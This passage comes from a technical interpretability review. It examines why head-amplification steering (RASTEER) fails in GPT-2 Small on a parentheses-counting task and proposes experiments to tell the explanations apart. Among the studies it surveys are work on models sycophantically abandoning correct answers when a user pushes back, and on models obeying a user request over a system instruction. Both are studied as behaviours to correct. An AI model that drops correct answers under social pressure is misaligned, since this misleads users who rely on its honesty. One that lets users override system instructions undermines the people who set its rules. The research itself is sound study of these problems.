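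Another set of results shows the opposite trend with size. Wang gave several models a sequence of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and measured how much better they predicted the copy. Induction heads copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Replacing the outputs of five induction heads in each model with their averages removed 60.8% of that improvement in GPT-2 Small, but only 4.7% in Medium and 3.6% in Large.

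Wang, unlike Gupta and colleagues, didn't match the models for the amount of damage, so these numbers are only weak evidence that GPT-2 Small compensates least and would be the easiest of the three to steer. Five heads are 3.5% of the heads in Small and 0.7% of those in Large, so they may do less of the copying in the larger models. The result for GPT-Neo-125M, which is about the size of GPT-2 Small, doesn't settle the question either. Losing five heads destroyed 63.7% of the benefit, but losing random sets of 32 heads destroyed between 64% and 97%, so Wang treats this model as a caveat.

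His results for GPT-2 Small are more useful for showing that the effects of heads don't always add up. Disabling head 11 in layer 4 removed 1.9% of the copying benefit, and disabling a group of 24 other heads removed 13.5%. Disabling all 25 together removed 72.9%, almost five times the sum. Direct contributions to the logits do add up, but a head's total effect can depend heavily on what other heads are doing. The same could be true when RASTEER amplifies dozens of heads at once.

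### Whether compensation could explain GPT-2 Small

None of these studies measured compensation on the parentheses task in any model. Rai and colleagues report only how often the steered models were right, which isn't enough to calculate $g$. They acknowledge that their method assumes contributions simply add up, and that it may overlook components that suppress noise.

Compensation could be the whole explanation only if later components offset much more of the edit in GPT-2 Small than in Medium, and did so on four parentheses but not on three. No published work suggests such a specific effect. It is more plausible that compensation plays a smaller role. If GPT-2 Small starts much further from the right answer on four parentheses than on three, a modest offset could keep the answer wrong on four without changing the answer on three.

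## Whether the right heads were chosen

An edit can also fail because the method picked the wrong heads. A better ranking could fix a failed edit only if some other set of heads, multiplied by an α in the same range, would have corrected the answer.

As far as direct contributions go, the best possible set is easy to describe. If $m_h$ is the margin of head $h$ against the model's strongest distractor, the sum of the margins in a set $S$ is largest when $S$ contains every head with a positive margin and no others:

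$$\max_S\sum_{h\in S}m_h=\sum_h\max(m_h,0).$$

Suppose the model's margin is −3 and the positive head margins add up to 5. Doubling those heads (α = 2) raises the model's margin to +2. If a ranking selects heads whose margins add up to only 2, the model's margin rises only to −1, and the failure is due to the choice of heads. But if all the positive margins add up to only 2.5, no ranking could succeed with α at 2 or below. Without published margins, we can't tell which case applies to GPT-2 Small.

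### Three scores that can disagree

RASTEER ranks heads by their logit-lens scores, and the circuit baseline ranks them by activation patching. Li and colleagues ranked them by the accuracy of a probe, a small classifier they trained on each head's activations.

A probe can be very accurate on a head that is useless to edit. It reads the activation before the head's output matrix $W_O$. As before, an edit of strength $c$ along the direction θ adds $c\,s\,\theta W_O$ to the residual stream. Its direct effect on the margin is

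$$c\,s\,\theta W_O(u_t-u_d),$$

where $u_t$ and $u_d$ are the columns of the unembedding matrix for the correct token and the distractor. The probe's accuracy depends only on how well θ separates the activations. The product above can be zero or negative even if the probe is never wrong.

The lens suits RASTEER's edit better, because amplifying a head adds more of the output that the lens scored. But RASTEER ranks heads by how often they favour the right token, not by how much. For example, one head might have a margin of 0.01 on every prompt, and another a margin of 3 on 60% of prompts and −1 on the rest. The first head passes the 70% accuracy test and the second fails, although the second has an average margin of 1.4.

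Patching also captures effects that pass through later layers, but the circuit baseline's failures in the smaller GPT-2 models suggest that patching can select heads that aren't useful to amplify.

Lens scores also depend on how the software handles the final normalisation, which Rai and colleagues' formulas leave out. Some software normalises an internal vector as if it were the whole residual stream, dividing it by its own standard deviation and adding the bias $b$. If it did this to every head, the bias would raise the same tokens' scores each time, whatever the head had copied. A head that scores the parenthesis tokens almost equally could then pass the accuracy test with this normalisation and fail without it, or the reverse.

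### Steering where the lens finds no answer

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested whether steering fails where the logit lens can't find the answer. It covered 12 tasks, such as naming capitals, forming plurals and spelling words backwards, in six models with seven to nine billion parameters. Nadaf took the average residual stream on prompts with worked examples, subtracted the average on prompts without them, and added the difference to the stream at one layer. Steering counted as successful if its average accuracy exceeded 10%. The answer counted as readable if, at the best layer of the unsteered model, the lens ranked the correct token in its top ten on more than 10% of prompts.

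Steering worked in 68 of the 72 pairs of task and model, but in ten of those the answer was not readable with the lens. Steering failed in the other four, although the answer was readable in three of them. On capitals in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, steering reached 88% accuracy (another table in the preprint gives 66.5%), while the lens found the answer on at most 5.6% of prompts.

The 5.6% comes from the last of the model's 32 layers, where the lens gives the model's own next-token prediction, so the unsteered model rarely predicted the capital as its next token. A difference in scoring also helps explain the gap. A steered answer counted if the right word appeared anywhere in up to five new tokens, whereas the lens test counted only the next token.

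The preprint's counts aren't entirely consistent either. A later analysis starts from 14 steerable but unreadable pairs instead of 10. Nadaf also writes that steering accuracy matched or exceeded lens accuracy for every task and model, which can't be true of the three pairs where only the lens succeeded. Two of those three involved rewriting text with the opposite sentiment, for which Nadaf used a different measure of readability.

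Nadaf recovered some of the missing answers with a stronger decoder, a small neural network trained to read the answer from the residual stream. It succeeded in five of the ten pairs. When the task was to name an object's usual colour, the network placed the right answer in its top ten on 82% to 88% of examples, but a control network trained on shuffled answers did at least as well. A few common colours cover most objects, so both networks could score highly without using any information about the particular object. Researchers who rank single heads by the raw accuracy of their probes could run into the same problem.

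Nadaf applied the lens to the steering vectors themselves, which is the most relevant test for the choice of heads. Even vectors that gave over 90% accuracy mostly favoured unrelated tokens. On average, only 0.3% to 3.5% of a vector's top 50 tokens were correct outputs for the task, depending on the model. A ranking based on the lens would have put these vectors near the bottom. Todd and colleagues built their function vectors by adding up head outputs, so some single heads could well be useful to edit despite unremarkable lens scores.

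These vectors often worked best in early layers, whereas the lens could usually decode the answer only from layer 22 onwards. Their effect must therefore depend on how later layers process them. Nadaf found signs that this processing differs between model families. After steering on object colours, the lens decoded the answer on 91.8% of prompts in the instruction-tuned Mistral model, up from 1.2%. In the base Llama model, it decoded the capital on at most 7.8% of prompts, even after successful steering. A lens-based ranking might therefore suit some families better than others, but this wouldn't explain why steering fails in only one of the four GPT-2 models.

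Nadaf also found that steering worked best on tasks the model could already do to some extent. Within each model, the correlation between unsteered and steered accuracy across tasks ranged from 0.72 to 0.87. GPT-2 Small's unsteered accuracy of 0% on four parentheses fits this pattern, but Medium, Large and XL also start at 0% and can be steered.

The study edits the whole residual stream and never ranks heads, so we can't use it to estimate how often a lens-based ranking misses a useful head. But it shows that a low lens score is poor evidence that an edit will fail. A high score is better evidence that an edit will help, at least when the edit multiplies the output the lens scored.

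### What happened when researchers chose single heads

Several recent studies edited selected heads and compared the result with a control. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) tried to stop models from abandoning a correct answer when the user replies "I don't think that's right, are you sure?". In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) tried to guide a very small model towards correct solutions to arithmetic puzzles. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) redirected GPT-2 Small heads that attend from a verb to its subject. The table also includes the maths study by Dutta and colleagues and *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, which is about making models follow a system instruction over a conflicting user request.

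| Study and model | Basis for choosing heads | Effect of the edit | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genadi and colleagues, Gemma-3-4B | Probe accuracy | Abandoned correct answers fell from 40.7% to 34.4% | 45.1% with random directions |
| Genadi and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | Probe accuracy | Abandoned correct answers fell from 51.7% to 25.0% | 42.7% with random directions |
| Dutta and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Lens score of the edit | Correct maths answers rose from 40.8% to 45.0% | 41.1% with random heads |
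| *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Llama-3.1-8B | Lens score of each part of the prompt | System instruction followed in 85.6% of cases, up from 6.6% | 10.8% with a more emphatic prompt |
| Nwadike and colleagues, 3 million parameters | Separation of correct and incorrect attempts | At best, 5 of 256 answers improved, while 3 or 4 got worse | Random heads did about as well |
| Timkey and Linzen, GPT-2 Small | Attention pattern | Preference for the true subject fell from 0.94 to 0.72 | Clearly stronger than random heads on one of two measures |

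The sycophancy results make Llama look much easier to steer than Gemma on some measures but not others. The share of correct answers after the user's challenge rose by similar amounts, from 42.6% to 53.6% in Gemma and from 37.2% to 49.3% in Llama. On questions from MMLU, the same edit reduced the share of abandoned answers by 7.6 percentage points in Gemma and 5.1 in Llama. On ARC, another set of exam questions, it reduced the share by 0.9 points in Gemma and 6.7 in Llama. Which model responds more can therefore depend on the questions, even with the same heads and the same edit.

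The random directions test the direction Genadi and colleagues added to the heads, not their choice of heads. Any set of heads might have worked with the right direction. Their comparison with other parts of the network is more informative about probes. In Gemma, a probe on the residual stream reached 99.6% accuracy and one on a feed-forward layer reached 97.3%. Yet editing those parts left the rate of abandoned answers at 41.2% and 43.9%, no better than the 40.7% before steering. So in these two parts, accurate probes did not mean that steering would work.

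Dutta and colleagues found the same problem within the set of attention heads. They re-ran inference-time intervention on three models and three sets of maths problems, editing the eight heads with the most accurate probes. This raised the score in only one of the nine combinations of model and dataset, while choosing heads by their own ranking raised it in all nine. On MATH-500, a set of harder problems, editing the heads with the most accurate probes cut Llama-3.1-8B's score from 42.4% to 23.6%.

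The comparison may exaggerate the role of head selection, though. Dutta and colleagues tried strengths between 8 and 32 for the probe-ranked heads, and a weaker edit might have done less harm. The two methods differ in depth as well as in how they score heads, since the probe-ranked heads could come from any layer, while the new method selects heads from a few late layers.

### Scoring the edit instead of the head

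The ranking by Dutta and colleagues puts the planned edit through the lens. They first had the model answer training problems without showing its work, and recorded the first token of each answer. Let $\Delta p$ be the vector that holds, for each token, its frequency at the start of correct answers minus its frequency at the start of wrong ones. The score of head $h$ is then

$$A_h=s_h\theta_hW_O^hW_U\,\Delta p.$$

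Everything before $W_U$ is the vector that one unit of strength adds to the residual stream. A high score means this vector raises the logits of tokens that correct answers tend to start with. In the paper's example, correct answers often started with "To" and wrong ones with a dollar sign.

This token starts an explanation rather than giving the answer, so after the edit the model is more likely to begin with words like "To find the total" and then work through the problem. Llama's average response on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, grew from 93 to 143 tokens, and its accuracy rose from 66.8% to 83.7%. The edit succeeds largely by making the model show its work, which may be easier than making it produce an answer it would otherwise get wrong. RASTEER cannot get the right number of parentheses this way, because the model has to produce the right token immediately.

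Dutta and colleagues tested their selection of heads more fairly than most, by comparing the selected heads with eight random heads from the same layers, edited with the same kind of direction and the same strength. The selected heads did better by 3.9 percentage points, or about 20 of the 500 problems. This comparison used Llama on MATH-500, where the method had its smallest gain, so it is weak evidence of how much selection mattered for the larger improvements. In a separate test on GSM8K, the benefit was concentrated in a few heads. Editing eight heads raised accuracy from 65.0% to 83.7%, and editing the top-ranked head alone raised it to 75.1%.

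Dutta and colleagues found scores close to zero in the first two-thirds of the network and a sharp rise in the last few layers. They conclude that the earlier heads contribute little to the output. But Nadaf found that adding a vector early in the network often works best, so the low scores may reflect the limits of the lens more than the heads. Dutta and colleagues also warn that the scores are unreliable for comparing heads at different depths, which is why they choose a range of layers first. RASTEER, by contrast, ranks heads from all layers together.

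*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* goes further by choosing heads anew for every prompt. It takes the token that the model is about to produce and calculates how much the system instruction and the conflicting user request each add to its logit through each head. It selects a head if

$$\phi_{\text{user}}>\phi_{\text{system}}+\epsilon,$$

where φ is the contribution from that part of the prompt and ε is a small threshold. In the selected heads, it then strengthens what they copy from the system instruction and weakens what they copy from the user's request. The score and the edit concern the same quantity, and the method doesn't need to know the right answer. It does need to know which part of the prompt should win, and a parentheses prompt has no such division.

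The effects are among the largest for any edit to selected heads. In the same test as in the table, the edit raised the rate at which Llama-3.1-70B followed the system instruction from 4.9% to 92.0%. Adding a sentence telling the model that it must always follow the instruction raised the rate only to 31.7%. The edit therefore does more than a firmer prompt, but this comparison doesn't test whether the choice of heads matters.

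### When selected heads do no better than random ones

Nwadike and colleagues trained a model from scratch on puzzles that require combining six numbers to reach a target. The model writes out its search, including where it abandons an attempt and backtracks, and solves 71% of the puzzles. By the end of a solution, probes could predict whether the answer would be correct, with a score of about 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

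None of the heads or directions the researchers tried made steering work reliably. They took directions from probes and from differences between average activations, varied the number of heads and the strength of the edit, and compared the selected heads with random ones. Each time, about as many answers got worse as got better. With the probe directions in all 22 of the model's heads, 3 of 256 answers improved and 7 got worse. Optimising vectors directly to make correct answers more likely brought no reliable gain either.

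A poor choice of heads probably isn't the reason. Editing every head, the residual stream or the feed-forward outputs didn't work any better, so there may have been no good place to add a fixed direction. Random sets of heads will also often include some of the selected ones, because there are only 22 to choose from. Three of the researchers had also worked on the sycophancy study, where similar probes led to successful edits in much larger models. The difference could come from model size or from the behaviour. One fixed direction may more easily encourage a model to keep an answer it has already given than to find the next step in a puzzle, which is different every time.

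The study of syntax heads is closer to the parentheses problem because it uses GPT-2 Small. Earlier researchers had identified four heads in this model that attend from verbs to their subjects. Timkey and Linzen used sentences such as "The flower by the bed is", which can continue with "blooming" (the flower) or "made" (the bed). At the verb, they forced the four heads to attend only to the wrong noun.

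The researchers measured the model's preference on a scale where 1 means it treats the sentence as if the flower were the only noun, and 0 as if the bed were. The edit lowered the score only from 0.94 to 0.72, but the score should have dropped below 0.5 if these heads determined the subject. The researchers also applied the edit to 500 random sets of four other heads and repeatedly resampled the sets and sentences. When they compared the two possible continuations, random heads had the larger effect in 12.3% of the samples, too many to rule out chance by the usual 5% standard. When they compared all next-word probabilities, the figure was 3.5%.

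So in GPT-2 Small, heads that appear to do a job may have little more influence on it than other heads. Timkey and Linzen suggest that the model may also have the same information elsewhere. He and colleagues had much more success on the Mary and John sentences, where three heads in this model were enough to change the answer. They had chosen those heads by replacing the heads' outputs and measuring the effect, not by looking at where the heads attended. The tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that GPT-2 Small has influential heads, and that choosing heads by what they seem to do can miss them.

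### Whether a ranking carries over

A ranking of heads that is good for one behaviour may be bad for another. In Gemma-3, Genadi and colleagues compared the 32 best heads for detecting sycophancy with the 32 best for detecting truthfulness and found that only 32% were the same. Steering towards truthfulness improved the model's answers both before and after the user challenged them, but it didn't make the model less likely to abandon a correct answer.

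Rankings carry over better between similar tasks. Dutta and colleagues took the heads, directions and strengths they had chosen on GSM8K and applied them unchanged to altered versions of its problems. Accuracy rose from 60.4% to 71.1% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 65.6% to 80.4% in Qwen3-4B. Settings chosen on another maths dataset and applied to harder competition problems helped Qwen3-4B much more than Llama, raising accuracy from 35.4% to 49.1% in Qwen3-4B but only from 21.5% to 22.7% in Llama.

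None of these studies reused one model's head ranking in a different model. It isn't clear what doing so would mean for GPT-2 Small and Medium, since head 6 in layer 7 of Small, for example, has no obvious counterpart in Medium. OpenAI trained the two models separately, and Small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, while Medium has 24 layers with 16 heads each.

### How well RASTEER's ranking suits GPT-2 Small

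RASTEER favours heads that are accurate on several sub-tasks, so editing only ten heads in GPT-2 Small could leave out the one head that is accurate for four parentheses. Editing 60 heads includes it but also amplifies 48 inaccurate heads, some of which may push the model towards the wrong answer.

GPT-2 Medium has the same problem, yet steering works there. The ranking can explain this difference only if it is worse in Small than in Medium, which nobody has shown. It might be worse because Small has fewer heads to choose from. If more than 84 of Small's 144 heads are harmful, meaning they have negative margins on four parentheses, then the 60 chosen heads must include some harmful ones. In Medium, more than 324 of the 384 heads would have to be harmful before this was certain.

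The circuit baseline also failed in GPT-2 Small, and the failure of two different rankings on the same task is some evidence that no good set of heads exists. But the baseline failed in Medium and Large too, where RASTEER did find good sets. Neither ranking was designed to find the best heads for four parentheses in GPT-2 Small, so a set that Rai and colleagues never tried could still work.

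## Tests that tell the explanations apart

Each explanation for the failure in GPT-2 Small implies different experimental results. Rai and colleagues published their code and ran all their experiments on an NVIDIA A100 graphics card, so the missing tests should be easy to run on a model this small.

The two tables below list what each explanation predicts for GPT-2 Small on four parentheses, often in comparison with GPT-2 Medium. "Margin" alone means the whole model's margin. Brackets mark cells whose results are already at least partly available, and a dash means the explanation makes no clear prediction.

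| Explanation | Accurate heads at several thresholds | F1 of all heads | Signed head margins | Raising α | Adding heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Fewer than in Medium (not found) | Fewer high scores than in Medium (not found) | Very few positive | Margin rises slowly | Margin stops rising after a few heads |
| Spread | Count climbs as the threshold falls | – | Many small positive ones | Margin rises slowly | Accuracy climbs with more heads (little gain by 60) |
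| Noisy promotion | – | Lower than in Medium (not found) | Near zero or negative, despite high scores for the right token | Margin flat or falling | Margin flat or falling |
| Weak contributions | No difference (found) | No difference (found) | Positive, but too small in total | Margin passes zero only above α = 2 | Margin rises but stays below zero |
| Effects through later layers | No difference (found) | No difference (found) | Large enough in total | Margin departs from the predicted line | Margin departs from the predicted line |
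| Wrong heads chosen | – | – | Large positive ones outside the chosen 60 | Margin flat or rising too slowly | Margin falls when harmful heads join |

| Explanation | Later components frozen | Last position only | Noisy heads silenced | Random heads | Each head alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | No change | No change | – | Chosen set slightly better | Very few heads help |
| Spread | No change | No change | Little change | Chosen set slightly better | Many heads help a little |
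| Noisy promotion | No change | No change | Margin rises | Chosen set no better | Many heads lower the margin |
| Weak contributions | No change | No change | Little change | Chosen set better, but answer still wrong | Chosen heads help, but only a little |
| Effects through later layers | Edit works | Edit works if the harm comes from earlier positions | – | – | Effects differ from lens margins |
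| Wrong heads chosen | No change | No change | Margin rises if the chosen set included them | Some random sets do better | The best heads are outside the chosen 60 |

The bracketed results cover less than the column headings suggest. Rai and colleagues counted accurate heads at one threshold, compared F1 only for the 60 amplified heads, and measured accuracy but not the margin as they added heads. They ran none of the tests in the second table on GPT-2 Small.

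### Measuring heads without steering

Researchers could repeat the head count by calculating each head's accuracy on the training prompts and counting the heads above 50%, 60% and so on up to 95%. GPT-2 Small and Medium each have one head above 70% on four parentheses, but that head's accuracy could be 71% in Small and 99% in Medium. A threshold of 75% would then leave Small with no accurate head, which would make scarcity look more plausible. If lowering the threshold to 50% added twenty heads in Small and only two in Medium, that would suggest spread.

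The F1 comparison needs all 144 heads in Small and all 384 in Medium. Because the totals differ, researchers should compare shares of heads and not numbers. One measure of the difference is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

$$D=\max_s\,\bigl|F_{\text{Small}}(s)-F_{\text{Medium}}(s)\bigr|,$$

where $F(s)$ is the share of a model's heads with an F1 of at most $s$. $D$ is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. With all the heads, $D$ has to reach about 0.13 to be significant at the 5% level, roughly half of what 60 heads from each model would require. The larger comparison has a drawback, though: most of the added heads probably have nothing to do with parentheses, and they could hide a difference among the few that do.

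Signed margins would be more informative than either measure. Researchers would calculate each head's margin against the model's strongest distractor on every prompt and average the results. All scores must use the same $\sigma$ from the unsteered run and include the learned weights $\gamma$. The margins of the heads, the feed-forward networks, the embedding and any bias terms should then add up to the model's margin, which makes it easy to catch mistakes.

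This test takes one unsteered run per prompt, which gives the model's margin $m$ and the sum $M$ for any set of heads. From these we can predict whether an α of 2 or less could correct the answer. Plotting the 60 amplified heads separately from the other 84 also helps, because large positive margins among the 84 would mean that RASTEER chose the wrong heads.

### Varying the size of the edit

The next test is to fix a set of heads, raise α in small steps from 0 to about 5, and record the accuracy, the average margin and the model's top token at each step. If contributions add up and the final normalisation has little effect, the margin follows the straight line $m+(\alpha-1)M$. If the line crosses zero at α = 2.6, say, the heads are too weak for RASTEER's range. If it is flat or falls, the amplified heads don't favour the right token on balance. If the slope differs clearly from $M$ even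 when α is close to 1, later components are changing the result. The top token would show whether an unrelated token takes over at high α.

Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), followed earlier work in reducing this kind of curve to one number. Braun added a vector to a model's residual stream at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, plotted the average logit difference between the desired and undesired answers, and took the slope of the best-fitting line. This slope would suit GPT-2 Small because it can show progress even when accuracy stays at 0%.

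Some methods are less sensitive to the strength of the edit. PASTA multiplies the chosen heads' attention to unmarked parts of the prompt by λ, and Zhang and colleagues found that its results changed little over a range of λ values. But they advise against setting λ to 0, because the chosen heads then stop attending to the unmarked text and performance suffers.

Researchers should make the same plots against the number of heads, from one to all 144. GPT-2 Small's accuracy barely improves up to 60 heads, but accuracy can hide changes in the margin, since two edits that both score 0% could leave the margin at −0.1 and −5. Zhang and colleagues also found it useful to plot more than one measure. As they steered more heads in LLaMA-7B, the model followed the formatting instruction more closely, but beyond a certain number of heads its answers inside the JSON got worse. They recommend steering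 50 to 150 heads as a compromise.

### Separating direct and indirect effects

To find out whether later components undo the edit, researchers can freeze them:

1. Run the model without steering and save the output of every head and feed-forward network at every position.
2. Multiply the saved outputs of the chosen heads by α, keep all other saved outputs as they were, and calculate the logits.
3. Steer the model normally, so that every component responds to the edit.

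The margin in the second step should match the one predicted from the lens scores, apart from the effect of the final normalisation. The change from the second step to the third is the combined indirect effect, including changes in the chosen heads. If the model gets the answer right in the second step but wrong in the third, indirect effects are undoing the edit. If it gets both wrong, the direct contributions were too small or pointed the wrong way.

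Unfreezing one layer at a time would show where any loss occurs. Researchers could also freeze only the attention weights of the later heads. If this restored the edit's effect, the problem would be that amplification had changed where those heads attend.

Another test is to amplify the heads only at the last token instead of at every token. This keeps their direct contributions but removes effects that pass through earlier positions. The reverse test, amplifying them everywhere except the last token, leaves only those effects.

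Nwadike and colleagues steered a puzzle-solving model before its first calculation, before every calculation, or before every calculation and at further points throughout its search. Steering at more points changed more answers, but mainly by making correct ones wrong. Their edit added a direction to the activations, so this result is a reason to run the test on RASTEER but not evidence of how it would turn out.

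### Silencing heads and choosing them at random

If noise is the problem, silencing the heads with the most negative margins while leaving the reliable heads alone should help. Replacing a head's output with its average over all four sub-tasks is less disruptive than setting it to zero, an input that later layers may never receive in normal use. Researchers should also silence an equal number of random heads as a control, since Ren and colleagues found that silencing random heads can badly damage a model. If the answer is corrected only when the targeted heads are silenced, those heads were promoting a wrong token.

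A random control is just as important for amplification. Researchers could draw 1,000 random sets of heads, amplify each one, and count how many raise the margin more than RASTEER's set. Sets of 60 are too large in GPT-2 Small, because a random set would share 25 heads with RASTEER's on average, compared with about nine in Medium. With sets of ten, the average overlap in Small is less than one head. The random heads should also come from the same layers as the chosen ones, or the comparison will partly measure the effect of depth.

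Nwadike and colleagues found that their chosen heads did no better than random ones, and their control was well designed. They tested several numbers of heads on 512 problems, with and without steering, and selected a strength separately for the chosen and the random heads. Tuning the strength only for the chosen heads would have put the random ones at a disadvantage. They also counted improved and worsened answers separately, because an edit that corrects 50 answers and spoils 50 others would otherwise seem to have no effect. In GPT-2 Small, every answer on four parentheses is already wrong, so none can get worse. Researchers would instead need to count the prompts on which the margin rises and those on which it falls.

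### Steering each head alone

Zhang and colleagues chose the heads for PASTA by steering each of LLaMA-7B's 1,024 heads individually. They tested each head on 1,000 training examples from each of four tasks: writing JSON, replacing "he" and "she" with "they", naming a person's occupation from a biography, and answering a question using a new fact that contradicts an older one.

They then ranked the heads for each task and kept those in the top $k$ for all four tasks. With $k$ at 300, 400 and 500, this left 25, 53 and 86 heads. Four unrelated rankings would share about 8, 24 and 58 heads by chance. So the tasks do seem to share useful heads, but many of the 86 may be there by chance.

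The effect of steering one head varied widely, even within a layer, and steering some heads made the model worse. On the JSON task, steering the selected set of heads worked clearly better than steering individual heads or whole layers. Ranking the heads didn't take much data. Heads chosen specifically for the JSON task gave 95.0% valid JSON when ranked with 200 examples, compared with 95.6% with 1,000.

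Choosing heads for a single task sometimes worked better than choosing heads that help on all tasks. In GPT-J, the average score across tasks was 93.3% with task-specific heads and 85.2% with shared heads. The difference was especially clear when Zhang and colleagues used heads chosen in LLaMA-7B to steer Vicuna-7B, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA-7B. The heads for the JSON task raised the share of valid JSON from 65.4% to 90.5%, but the shared heads raised it only to 66.1%.

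This matters for GPT-2 Small because RASTEER also prefers heads that are useful on several sub-tasks. A direct test would amplify each of the 144 heads alone, measure the change in the margin on the four-parentheses sub-task, and then steer the heads that helped most. This test could miss heads that help only in combination, but testing every pair is also feasible, as He and colleagues showed on another task.

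### An example with two invented models

Models C and D get every four-parenthesis prompt wrong, with a margin of −2. In each model, a method like RASTEER selects four heads, which give the following scores on every prompt:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1: correct token, distractor | 6, 3 | 6, 5 |
| Heads 2 to 4, each: correct token, distractor | 3.8, 4 | 3, 4 |
| Sum of the four margins ($M$) | +2.4 | −2 |

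We assume that no other token scores higher with these heads, that the remaining heads have tiny negative margins, and that only direct contributions count. Under these assumptions, Head 1 is the only accurate head in each model. All four heads promote both tokens, because each score is at least half of the head's highest. If they also promote the four-parenthesis token on all prompts that need a different token, each has an F1 of 0.67. The remaining heads have the same F1 scores in both models.

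| Test | Model C | Model D | Does it reveal the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count accurate heads at any threshold | 1 | 1 | No |
| Compare F1 distributions | Same as D | Same as C | No |
| Compare head margins | +3 and three of −0.2 | +1 and three of −1 | Yes |
| Amplify all four heads, α = 2 | Margin +0.4 | Margin −4 | Yes |
| Raise α further | Right above α = 1.83 | Wrong at every α above 1 | Yes |
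| Amplify only head 1, α = 2 | Margin +1 | Margin −1 | Yes |
| Silence heads 2 to 4 | Margin −1.4 | Margin +1 | Yes |
| Amplify four random other heads, α = 2 | Margin about −2, worse than the chosen set | Margin about −2, better than the chosen set | Yes |
| Freeze later components, or steer only the last position | Same as normal steering | Same as normal steering | No |

The margins and the silencing test show that heads 2 to 4 in Model D promote the distractor too strongly. Amplifying head 1 alone would also correct the answer, but only with α above 3. The models look the same by head count and F1 score, even though the same edit corrects one and makes the other worse.

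### What a comparison of two models can show

If two models match on one factor, as GPT-2 Small and Medium do on head count, that factor can't be the only reason steering works in one and not the other. But the models still differ in their layers, width, training and many other ways, any of which could be responsible.

A comparison within GPT-2 Small would be more closely matched, because differences between models could not affect it. Steering works on three parentheses and fails on four, with the same weights, heads and α. Measuring $m$ and $M$ on both sub-tasks could show whether the model starts further behind on four or its heads contribute less.

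Similar-looking distributions are weak evidence that two models don't differ. To show that they are equivalent, researchers have to decide in advance how large a difference would matter and then rule out anything that large. Suppose that F1 has a standard deviation of 0.2 among the heads of each model. For two groups of 60 heads, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

$$0.2\sqrt{\frac{2}{60}}\approx 0.037.$$

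Even if the two averages were identical, a true difference of about 0.07 in either direction would remain plausible. Nobody has measured how much a difference of that size would change the margin.

This calculation is also too optimistic because it treats the heads as independent samples. Heads in one model learn together, and each reads what earlier heads have added to the residual stream. If the scores of $n$ heads have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they provide about as much information about an average as

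$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent heads. With 60 heads and a correlation of only 0.1, that is about nine. And if the question is why some models respond to steering and others don't, what counts is the number of models. Sixty heads from Small and sixty from Medium are then just two observations.

The prompts aren't independent either. They use numbers from 100 to 999, so each sub-task has only 900 possible prompts, and the training, development and test sets contain 650 examples in total. A score of 0% on Rai and colleagues' 150 test prompts is therefore close to a single observation repeated 150 times.

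A single failing model can't establish a general cause. GPT-2 Small has the fewest heads, layers and parameters of the seven models, so any of the three separates it from the six in which steering worked. The failing model has a two in seven chance of ranking first or last on a property unrelated to steering, so someone who checked ten such properties would expect about three to separate it from the others.

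### Testing predictors on many cases

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested two possible predictors of steering success in the chat version of Llama2-7b, using 36 datasets. Each dataset contains two-choice questions about one behaviour or attitude of an AI assistant. This shorter paper comes from the same project as Braun's thesis.

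For each dataset, the researchers ran the model on 250 questions, once with the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the other answer. They calculated the difference $\Delta_i$ between the two residual stream vectors at layer 13 and averaged these differences to get a steering vector $s$. Then they added $s$ to the residual stream on 500 other questions and measured how the logit difference between the two answers changed.

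The vectors helped on average, but on about a third of the questions they pushed the model towards the wrong answer. This share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. The researchers then tested whether they could predict these differences from the training activations. One predictor was directional agreement, which is the average cosine similarity between the individual differences $\Delta_i$ and $s$. The other was how well $s$ separates the two kinds of answers:

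$$d'=\frac{|\mu_+-\mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(v_++v_-)}}.$$

Here $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average positions of the two groups of activations along $s$, and $v_+$ and $v_-$ are their variances. Datasets with higher values of either predictor had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which the vector backfired.

In his thesis, Braun found that the differences $\Delta_i$ cancelled out more in datasets that were harder to steer. Their average length was about twice the length of $s$ in the easiest datasets and more than four times in the hardest. He also ruled out the explanation that the differences in hard datasets varied too much in length for one steering strength to suit them all. Relative to their average, the lengths varied about as much in easy datasets as in hard ones.

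He also checked whether the results depended on how he measured separation. Three other measures along the same direction agreed with $d'$. But $d'$ along a direction from linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for separating groups, did not correlate significantly with $d'$ along $s$. All of these results are correlations from one model and concern vectors in the residual stream. Braun and colleagues expect their findings to apply to function vectors, which are sums of attention head outputs, but did not test this.

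A similar study of attention heads could treat each combination of model and sub-task as one case. It could cover the GPT-2 family, the five models with GPT-2 Small's architecture but different seeds, and Pythia models of several sizes, and could test square brackets and braces as well as parentheses. For each case, researchers would record the number of accurate heads, the average F1, $m$, $M$ and the size of the indirect effects. They would then measure two outcomes, the slope of the margin as α rises and the smallest α that corrects the answer. If contributions add up, $M$ will predict the slope almost by definition, so the cases where it doesn't would be the most informative.

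With 36 independent cases, a rank correlation of about 0.33 is significant at the 5% level, while with seven cases it must be about 0.79. Cases from the same model are not independent, so researchers should estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole models. They should also leave some models out when they choose the predictors, then try to predict whether steering will work in each of those models before editing any heads.
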